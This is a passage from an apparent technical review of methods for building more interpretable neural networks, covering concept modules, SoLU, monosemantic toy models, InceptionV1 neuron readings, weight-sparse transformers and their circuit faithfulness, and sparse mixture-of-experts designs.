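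In a more controlled comparison, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept module, using amounts of compute that varied about a thousandfold. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the module carries a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The module's share of the parameters does fall, from 89% in the smallest models to 4% in Steerling. But this also makes the trend hard to interpret, since the smallest concept models were unusually overloaded and had the most room to improve.

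The estimates are also very uncertain. Madsen and colleagues estimated that, with unlimited training and size, the loss of a diffusion model with concepts would approach 1.94, with a 90% interval from about 0.14 to 2.47. For the same design without concepts, they estimated 2.66, with an interval from about 1.95 to 2.84. The results are good evidence against the idea that any harm to performance from concepts grows sharply with scale, but they can't establish how much harm there would be in a much larger model.

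### Whether the concepts control the output

All of these measurements come from Guide Labs. Outsiders can examine the model. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes a developer running it on a small Nvidia computer, but this doesn't test whether the model's concepts have the right names.

The outside critic simulus argued in a LessWrong post, *simulus shortform*, that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't drive its decisions. The design partly answers this objection, since the concept directions do add to the token scores. But a direction could still represent something other than the concept it is named for, or the transformer could make the important decisions earlier and pass the result along.

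Guide Labs' own steering test bears on this. If "contract law" means contract law inside the model, then adding its direction should make the model write about contract law. The company tried this with 72 randomly chosen concepts on a version from late in the main training run, and compared it with simply describing the concept in the prompt. An AI judge scored the text from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept present | Quality of writing |
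|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 |

The directions clearly had an effect, slightly stronger than the prompt's, but they were not reliable controls. Steering made the writing worse, and roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, a problem that Madsen and colleagues associate with the less common concepts. They attribute these problems to the model never having encountered steering during training, and they added a steering phase to the next stage of training to correct this.

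## Changing the architecture to make neurons easier to read

Guide Labs chose Steerling's named concepts, then trained the model to match them. A less demanding approach is to let the model learn its own concepts, but change the architecture so that each concept is more likely to get its own neuron. This requires no labels in advance, but people still have to work out what each neuron means after training.

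The best-known deliberate attempt changed a single function in a language model. More surprisingly, an old image classifier reportedly became readable after its designers made ordinary improvements for other reasons.

### A function that favours single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the MLP layers. Ordinary activation functions, such as the ReLU, treat each neuron separately. The new function, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

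```
SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)
```

Here x is the list of the neurons' inputs. The softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs taking most of the total, and each input is then multiplied by its share. With four neurons, it works like this:

| Inputs | Shares | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 |
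| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A feature with its own neuron, as in the first row, passes through almost intact, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three-quarters of its strength. This should make training more likely to give important features their own neurons.

Elhage and colleagues trained SoLU models with between 1 and 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, and compared them with ordinary models of the same sizes. Three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each of ten models without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages that strongly activated it. A neuron counted as interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activity.

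In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. That is a difference of about five neurons in 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the largest model benefited less. Its neurons may have represented more sophisticated ideas that people could not identify in two minutes, or something about training deep models may have weakened the effect.

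One rater, who was less willing to ignore weak activity, accepted about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%. All three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons.

SoLU also helped Elhage and colleagues make sense of early layers, where they had previously made almost no progress. Some early neurons joined tokens back into words, such as "Trend" and "ing" into "Trending". Others distinguished the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Neurons near the output turned words back into tokens. One was active after the token "st" and made "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "stragglers". In the layers between, one neuron was active on numbers only when they counted people.

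The one-layer model allowed a better test of these descriptions, because a neuron's weights show directly which tokens it makes more likely. One neuron was active on base64, a way of writing data as seemingly random letters and digits. If that description was right, the neuron should make more base64 text likely, and its weights did raise the probability of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words.

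### The features that SoLU hid

With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models that were 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a normalisation step after SoLU, which subtracts the average from the layer's outputs and rescales them to a standard size. The models then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%. Scores on most other tests were also similar to those of ordinary models, though the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions.

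Unfortunately, the normalisation partly undoes what SoLU does. The next table leaves out the adjustments that a normalisation step usually learns during training:

| Inputs | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The largest output in the first row is about ten times the largest in the second after SoLU, but less than twice as large after normalisation. A feature spread over two neurons can therefore look negligible after SoLU but still reach the next layer at full strength. The raters looked at the activity before normalisation, so they would have missed such a feature.

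The competition between neurons changes the numbers a person sees inside the model, but not how the model behaves. The softmax divides every output in the layer by the same total, and normalisation then reverses this division. A model that used x × eˣ instead, with no competition, would behave identically.

Elhage and colleagues found signs of these hidden features. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. The neuron's weak activity was much more likely to be unrelated to either word after normalisation than before it. The researcher knew which examples came from before and which from after, but the difference was large.

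They also saw the results as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because performance fell when SoLU suppressed overlapping features and recovered when normalisation let them back in. But normalisation may also have made the models easier to train, which was the original reason for adding it.

A note added to the paper later casts more doubt on the ratings. A neuron's strongest activity can have one clear theme while its weaker activity is a mixture, especially in a model designed to make strong activity clean. The 60% figure therefore means that most neurons had an obvious theme when they were very active, not that people understood 60% of them. Elhage and colleagues also warned that someone who looked only at SoLU's outputs could wrongly believe they had seen every feature.

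### Equal loss with clean or mixed neurons

Changing how a network is trained may make its neurons easier to read, even without a new activation function. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that the same small network could reach the same loss with neurons that each respond to one feature or with neurons that respond to several, depending on how they trained it.

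In the main task, a network received 512 features compressed into 64 numbers and had to recover the originals. About eight features were present at a time. The network had 1,024 neurons, enough for each feature to have its own.

Jermyn and colleagues measured how close a neuron came to responding to only one feature by dividing its strongest response to any feature by the sum of its responses to all the features. A neuron that responds at 0.9 to one feature and 0.1 to another scores 0.9. They called a neuron monosemantic, or single-meaning, only if it scored above 0.999.

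Jermyn and colleagues first varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The networks all reached the same loss, but higher learning rates produced more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features, and they could not work out what algorithm those networks used.

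The monosemantic neurons all had a negative bias, a number added to a neuron's input before the ReLU, which kept each one inactive unless its feature was strongly present. This is the same kind of threshold that removed the false readings in the pentagon example. So Jermyn and colleagues tried starting every neuron with a bias of about −1. At first no neuron was active, so the network could not learn, but a slow decay moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to activate. Networks trained this way had mostly monosemantic neurons at every learning rate, without a higher loss.

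In this case, training sometimes missed a readable solution that it reliably reached from a different starting point. As with the two skull networks, the loss did not show which kind of network training had produced.

The result depended on having enough neurons. The networks that started with a negative bias did slightly better than the others when there were more neurons than features, but slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons. Extra neurons require more computation, and when Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce it by removing connections at random, the loss rose substantially. The number of features present at once also mattered. When a typical input contained about 128 features, twice the number of dimensions available, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

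On a harder task, in which the network had to recover the absolute values of the features, making the neurons readable required a negative starting bias and either a high learning rate or a slower decay of the bias. On this task, the more readable networks also had a lower loss.

Nobody knows how the number of features in a large model compares with its number of neurons, so it is hard to say which of these results would apply to such models. Other research is inconclusive. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, cites one study in which making neurons less monosemantic improved performance and another in which more monosemantic models had greater capacity.

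### The neuron for cats and cars

The accidental case involves InceptionV1 (or GoogLeNet), a 2014 image classifier with 6.8 million parameters. Many early researchers doubted that the neurons of such networks meant anything. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

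In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) were more optimistic after spending thousands of hours studying neurons, many of them in InceptionV1. They gave seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. For example, the neurons responded to artificial drawings of curves, and when the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped responding while the detector for the next angle started to respond. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the trained ones.

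Other neurons were more confusing. The most famous, number 55 in layer 4e, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To find out what activated it, researchers used feature visualisation, which repeatedly adjusts an image to make a neuron as active as possible. The images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron was not responding to anything that cats and cars have in common.

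*What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory explanation, describes a way to test whether a neuron that responds to cats and cars is detecting sleekness. If it is, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to the explanation, researchers who ran experiments like this found that only cats and cars did.

Neurons like this make it much harder to read a network's connections. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues also described a circuit in which information about cars passed into a group of neurons that seemed to detect dogs. They thought the network was storing its car feature in the dog neurons, and called this superposition.

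In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped to write the original paper, rejected both readings in an essay. According to the Chinese technology site 雷峰网's account of the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. The pointed face of a fox, a burst of flame and the spray from a fireboat activate it, while round things such as balls and wheels push it in the opposite direction. The supposed dog neurons detect an object that faces the camera and has two matching sides. This helps the network recognise both dogs and cars, and tracing and ablation experiments suggested that the signal goes on to the circuits for both. Cammarata found nothing later in the network that extracted a hidden car signal from the dog neurons.

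If the new readings are right, the old visualisation method partly caused the earlier misreadings. InceptionV1 was trained on many photographs of cats and dogs, so a method that generates the image that most activates a neuron can add whiskers and fur even when the neuron mainly detects a shape. Cammarata's newer method keeps the network's activity closer to what real photographs produce. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) provides independent evidence that synthetic images are a poor guide. People in the study saw examples of what activates a neuron and tried to predict its response to other images. Synthetic images helped them less than real photographs did.

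The foxes and flames are good evidence that the neuron responds to more than cats and cars. They are weaker evidence that it detects V shapes, since people can find a V in many pictures and a V doesn't obviously explain the cat legs. The tests for curve detectors would work well here. If the neuron detects V shapes, a plain drawing of a V should activate it, and turning the V or rounding off its point should change the activation predictably.

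The neuron's negative response to round things may help a person guess what it does, but InceptionV1's ReLUs set every negative value to zero. The next layer therefore receives the same zero from this neuron for a wheel as for anything else that doesn't activate it.

Another way to deal with confusing neurons is to look for meaning in combinations of them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found that at least some seemingly uninterpretable neurons helped represent features that people could interpret. Some confusing neurons may therefore be parts of a larger pattern, while others were misread.

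### Retraining the classifier

When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons. 雷峰网 gives the early estimate as about 5%. Cammarata trained a version with architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easily interpretable and that the rest of the network is "broadly legible".

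Cammarata blames the original result on architectural problems that overloaded the later layers, made worse by weak tools. Cammarata credits the improvement to changes that designers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Residual connections, which work like a transformer's residual stream, are a plausible example. InceptionV1 lacks them, so each layer has to pass on everything that later layers will need as well as compute anything new. Most later designs have them, including ConvNeXt, which 雷峰网 names as a modern architecture with a readable last layer. Finding out which change matters most would require training networks that differ by only one change.

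Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. Where a small network might have one neuron that responds to many kinds of car, a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. Elhage and colleagues had noticed something similar in SoLU models, where a small model's neuron for hexadecimal numbers seemed to split into neurons for individual hexadecimal characters in a larger model.

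A more extreme experiment reduced one early layer, 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons had broader but still recognisable meanings, even though the lack of space might have led the network to pack unrelated features together. One neuron responded to curves and rings, and replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy models, networks packed features together only when each feature was rare. Curves and rounded shapes are common in photographs, so the theory doesn't clearly predict that a tiny early layer would mix unrelated features. Rare features, such as particular objects, would be a better test.

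The headline comparison also changes both the network and the tools used to examine it. "Almost none" describes the original network examined with the old tools, and "99–100%" describes an improved network examined with new ones. According to 雷峰网, the new tools also make the original network much easier to interpret. Cammarata says that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained, so the architecture probably matters. To find out how much, someone would need to rate neurons from both networks with the same tools, without knowing which network each neuron came from.

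Elhage and colleagues did this for SoLU. Their raters were also authors of the paper, but the blinding gave them less chance to favour their own model. Cammarata's figure comes from an informal essay presented as a working hypothesis, although readers can browse the network and check the neurons. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch.

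The last layer may also be an easy place to find clean neurons. In the original network it has 1,024 neurons, which feed directly into a choice between 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. A well-trained network could plausibly have a neuron there for each breed. People can easily name such a neuron, but they learn little from the name about how the network recognised the dog.

### How a neuron might gain new meanings

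Some neurons still respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata thinks most of these cases come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. In a language model, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an image example from 雷峰网, a neuron that first responded to fields of yellow rapeseed flowers came to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs standing in the fields, and eventually broccoli.

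Watching the neuron during training shows the steps between rapeseed and broccoli, a combination that might seem arbitrary in the finished neuron. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and found that even these had come to respond to new things that were reasonably related to the old ones.

Researchers can test recursive generalization against superposition by checking whether a neuron's meanings are related. They should be under recursive generalization, but superposition allows them to be unrelated.

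Given enough steps, someone could connect almost any two objects by their colour, shape or usual surroundings. A fair test of whether a neuron's meanings are related would mix real neurons with invented ones, made by combining the meanings of different neurons at random. People who didn't know which were which would look for connections in both, and the results would show whether they found better ones in the real neurons. In a stricter test, someone would look at a neuron partway through training and predict what it will respond to next.

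Even if the idea is right, it explains why a neuron has several meanings but doesn't remove them. The next layer still receives one number that could mean rapeseed or broccoli, so it has to use other neurons to tell them apart, as does a person reading the weights. Related meanings are easier to deal with because the next layer often doesn't need to separate them. For example, a layer that detects plants can use the rapeseed-and-broccoli neuron as it is.

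Cammarata makes a similar argument about much larger language models, which inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, disputes.

### What people can predict about a neuron

The results of the largest test with outside raters are less encouraging for modern vision models. Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 neurons and similar units in nine networks. People saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, then judged which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would score 50%.

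With real photographs as examples, people scored about 80% for all nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. Neither larger networks nor more data made the units easier to interpret. People scored worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study. Scores also dropped sharply when the two new photographs were less extreme examples.

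This result and the claim that modern architecture made the same old classifier readable are based on different measurements, although they seem to contradict each other. Zimmermann and colleagues picked units at random from many layers, while Cammarata's most impressive figure is for the last layer. Cammarata also credits changes in architecture rather than scale, although this doesn't explain why ConvNeXt did worse.

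The tasks also differ. Someone who sees both cats and cars among the nine examples can pick a new photograph of a car without knowing what connects the two. A neuron with several meanings can therefore score well, which may be why GoogLeNet did well in this test despite its reputation. A person could also give a neuron a convincing name and then fail to predict its response to ordinary photographs. Running the same test on the original and retrained versions of InceptionV1 would be a good check on Cammarata's result, especially with the harder photographs.

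Even if every neuron in a network passed, the network would not be fully explained. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that large language models have millions of neurons, and that a complete list of their meanings would not give an overall picture of the model. A small classifier has the same problem to a lesser degree. Knowing that one neuron detects wheels and another detects windows doesn't show how the network combines them to recognise a car, or what it will do with a car that has no visible wheels. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

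The hand-written curve detectors come closest to this kind of explanation. Olah and colleagues understood the connections well enough to write their own and get similar behaviour, but only for one family of neurons in an early layer. A comparable test for a whole classifier would be to predict which new photographs it will misclassify, using the named neurons and their connections.

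## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

It is hard to work out how the neurons in an ordinary transformer combine, because each one connects to every dimension of the residual stream, which often has thousands. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed most of these connections by training small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

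This should discourage superposition because a spread-out feature takes many connections to use. A neuron needs 100 weights to read all of a feature stored across 100 dimensions of the residual stream, but only one if the feature has a dimension to itself. Correcting the interference between overlapping features also takes more weights. An ordinary model has those weights anyway, but a sparse model has a fixed number of non-zero weights, so using more for this leaves fewer for other computations. Gao and colleagues could also widen the residual stream without adding non-zero weights, which gave the features more dimensions to occupy.

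### Training and pruning

Training starts with a dense model, in which nearly all weights are non-zero. After each step, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps usually shrinks over the first half of training until it reaches the target. A weight at zero can become non-zero again if a later step makes it large enough. The models also have a mild limit on activity, which allows about a quarter of the values at each point to be non-zero. A separate table records which tokens tend to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to store this information.

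Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and for each one looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They treated the model as a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

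To find a circuit, the researchers gave every node a switch and used a second round of gradient descent to learn which switches to turn off. This round left the model's weights unchanged and lowered both the error on the task and the number of remaining nodes. A node that is off stays fixed at its average value over the training data. The researchers usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

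### How one model closes a string

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for matching the marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues could follow all of it. Its main parts are two neurons and one attention head. The head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token to determine where to attend, then copies a "value" from there.

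1. The token that opens the string, `("` or `('`, enters the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read it. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of mark. The "quote type classifier" is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The last token's query is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the last token.
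4. A positive result makes `")` more likely, and a negative result makes `')` more likely.

The circuit is sufficient for the task, because the model still closes strings almost perfectly when everything outside the circuit is switched off. Gao and colleagues also did the reverse test on their circuits, switching off only the circuit. Performance fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary too. Unlike some circuits in *Sparse Transformer*, they had no effective backup elsewhere in the model.

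They also checked parts of the explanation on ordinary training data. Replacing the query with a constant everywhere raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as removing the query did, so treating it as constant was a reasonable simplification. The head's output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though Gao and colleagues chose this as an unusually clean example. The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's relevant channels to the rest of the network.

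### Circuit sizes and the cost of sparsity

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had a similar loss on the training text. Averaged across tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller for the same performance. Circuit size and general ability depended on how they trained the models:

| Change | General ability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| More zeros in a model of the same size | Worse | Smaller |
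| A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Generally larger |

The second row is the most encouraging because it suggests that making models wider can improve both their ability and their readability. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

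Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. On an Nvidia H100, the circuits for block multiplication are about 16 times faster than the rest of the chip. Training also has to keep track of the weights at zero, because any of them might become nonzero again. Better software could reduce the compute needed, but Gao and colleagues think that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones, and are unlikely to reach the level of the best models. SoLU needed almost no extra compute, but it changed the network far less.

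### Predicting a mistake

A person who understands a circuit should be able to say when it will fail. Gao and colleagues tried this on a task in which the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. One attention head in the circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold, so the circuit doesn't count brackets exactly.

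This method can confuse nested lists with flat ones. In a made-up example with 20 tokens of text, two open brackets give an average of 0.1 and one gives 0.05, so a threshold of 0.075 separates nested lists from flat ones. But in 40 tokens, two open brackets also give 0.05, so a long nested list looks flat. A stray open bracket in a comment can also make a flat list look nested.

Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit, and the model made them. Long lists caused errors in the pruned circuit, the complete model, and dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is the paper's best evidence that people had understood something about the model, because it could easily have been wrong. The dense models' errors suggest that they also average over the text, although a model could fail on long lists for other reasons.

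The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit as only partly disentangled. In the larger circuits, some nodes still do several jobs, and others carry information in how active they are as well as in whether they are active.

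OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted. In a comment on leogao's (2025) forum post announcing the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale to things such as a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect people to need automated help to read such large circuits, and accept that some abilities may have no simple description.

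### Bridges to a dense model

Since sparse training takes too much compute to use on the best models, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model with "bridges" to the dense model before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates it back.

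The training loss penalises inaccurate translations. It also covers mixed runs, in which one model processes the text up to some layer and the other takes over from there. The prediction should match the dense model's own, whichever model finishes the run.

Bridges let a researcher change one readable node in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. Gao and colleagues tried this twice with four-layer models. In the first test, they gave the models a double-quoted string and set the sparse model's quote-type node to the value it would have for a single-quoted string. Translating this change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second, they changed a node that tracks whether a line starts with a word such as "while" or "if", because such lines end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to put a colon after "return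 True", but the effect was weaker.

These preliminary results show that a node in the sparse model can correspond to something that affects the dense model's output. The dense model may still determine the type of quotation mark differently, because the sparse model is trained through the bridges to match the dense model's activity and predictions, but not its individual connections.

### Circuits that the model doesn't use

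In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, but on a third task only some of them did, and the difference was smaller. Drori also found several signs that pruning can produce a circuit the original model doesn't use.

In one task, the model reads the start of a sentence about a named person and must continue it with "he" or "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsensical ones, "is" for men and "when" for women. Pruning still found a circuit that gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy, though it used about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real task. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so pruning had probably built the circuit by choosing which nodes to switch off.

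Circuits for the real tasks had problems too, because pruning changed what some of their parts did. One attention head attended to the person's name in the original model but attended equally to every token in the pruned model. In another circuit, a node responded to male names before pruning and to female names afterwards.

The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every sentence Drori used for pruning had one male name and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Sentences with two names of the same gender distinguish these rules, and the complete model got 81% of them right. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that were almost always wrong on the same-gender sentences, so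 the rule those circuits follow can't explain the model's behaviour.

Drori traced part of the problem to normalisation. Pruning weakens the overall activity, so the final normalisation step scales it up more, and a few nodes can have a much larger effect than they did before pruning. Holding the scaling at its original values did not fully solve the problem. It led to much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model but worse in another.

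These results don't overturn the explanation of the string circuit, which Gao and colleagues also tested in the unpruned model. Drori set the nodes outside a circuit to zero instead of their averages because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that using averages might have been more faithful, but that the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. The results make the 16-fold difference in circuit size harder to interpret, because a small circuit is only useful if the model relies on it. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) gives a similar warning, based on models that suggest steps in computer-checked proofs. These models have about 416 million weights, up to 90% of which are zero.

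A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant node's value with its value on a random other input. Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that this test was much harder to pass than the one using averages. A commenter on Drori's post suggested switching off random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that pruning can't rely on one combination being off. Drori points out that the problem is with the pruning method, and that sparse training may still produce more readable models.

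### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights without pruning. They asked whether a short rule could describe when a weight matters across the kind of text the model was trained on.

The researchers set each sampled weight to zero, one at a time, and found where the model's predictions changed most. An AI model then wrote possible rules for those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, the researchers kept the weight only where the rule applied, which had to restore at least 75% of the lost performance. Keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply could restore at most 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of the text. The last column below counts only weights whose rules did reliably well on ten samples of new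 text.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model (general text) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Most of the dense model's weights that had seemed readable failed when tested on new text. Some of the gap between the models may come from measurement, because a single weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect that is hard to distinguish from noise.

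The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does. They also mention only nearby tokens, so they miss weights that depend on broader meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. About 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model did not pass. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have explanations if the zero weights are included, but a zero weight is a missing connection and needs no explanation.

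### Cheaper ways to make models sparse

Deleting weights from a finished model may not be enough to make it understandable. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular. Other researchers have found more promising ways to start from an existing model.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced each weight matrix with the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. The numbers passed from the first matrix to the second become new units to study, each with only a few connections. When they did this to all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the non-zero values lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained from scratch to be sparse with the same number of non-zero weights.

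The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for sparse training. The 20.6 million excludes the text GPT-2 originally trained on, which is reasonable if the aim is to understand an existing model. On two of four tasks, the two methods gave circuits of broadly similar quality. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuit did little or no harm to its performance, while removing the converted model's circuits did harm its performance.

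The comparison used models with about 32% of their weights left, so it doesn't show what happens at the extreme sparsity where Gao and colleagues found their cleanest circuits. Yan and colleagues also converted single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. They checked what the new units meant only on a small scale. In a GPT-2 circuit for choosing a larger number, four of the six units they examined seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements.

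Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, left the weights dense and removed attention links between tokens instead. They gave each possible link a gate that is open or shut, then trained existing models to open as few gates as possible while keeping the loss near a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links with a target loss of 3.50, compared with the original model's loss of 3.48. OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44% with a target of 2.29, compared with an original loss of 2.25.

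Explaining 90% of a model's preference for the right answer then took 5 to 97 times fewer attention links, depending on the task. For copying a sequence of letters, it took nine of GPT-2's attention heads instead of 61. So much of the attention in these models was unnecessary, at least for predicting text. But the MLP layers were as dense as before, and knowing which token a head reads from doesn't explain what those layers do with the information.

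### Many small experts

Another approach builds on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts to run. In the usual design, every expert can write to all of the residual stream, so their outputs overlap. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave each expert its own dimension of the stream to write to, while still letting it read the whole stream. Each layer had 768 experts, and the router chose 38 of them per token.

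They compared this with two other designs that used about the same compute per token. To measure readability, they had an AI model describe each dimension of a layer's output, based on passages where that dimension was strongly active. The score was higher if the description fitted new passages for that dimension better than other dimensions' descriptions did.

| Design | Loss | Readability |
|---|---|---|
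| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Separate dimension for each expert | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 |

The new design was more readable than the dense model and predicted text slightly better, though it had more than twice as many weights in total. It had a much higher loss than the standard mixture of experts, so it gave up predictive performance for interpretability. This second comparison matters more in practice because mixtures of experts are now the usual design for large language models.

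In one test of the readable dimensions, Mankash and colleagues took seven values that were active after "A right angle is 90" and added them to the model's activity after "A rectangle has four". The predicted next word changed from "sides" to "degrees". So the seven dimensions affected the prediction as their meaning suggested, but this was a single, hand-picked example.

The low score for the standard design seems to conflict with *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), which found that neurons in ordinary mixtures of experts were more readable than those in dense models, especially when the mixture ran only a small share of its experts at a time. The paper measured readability by testing how well the best single neuron could detect each concept, across 12 models and 58 concepts.

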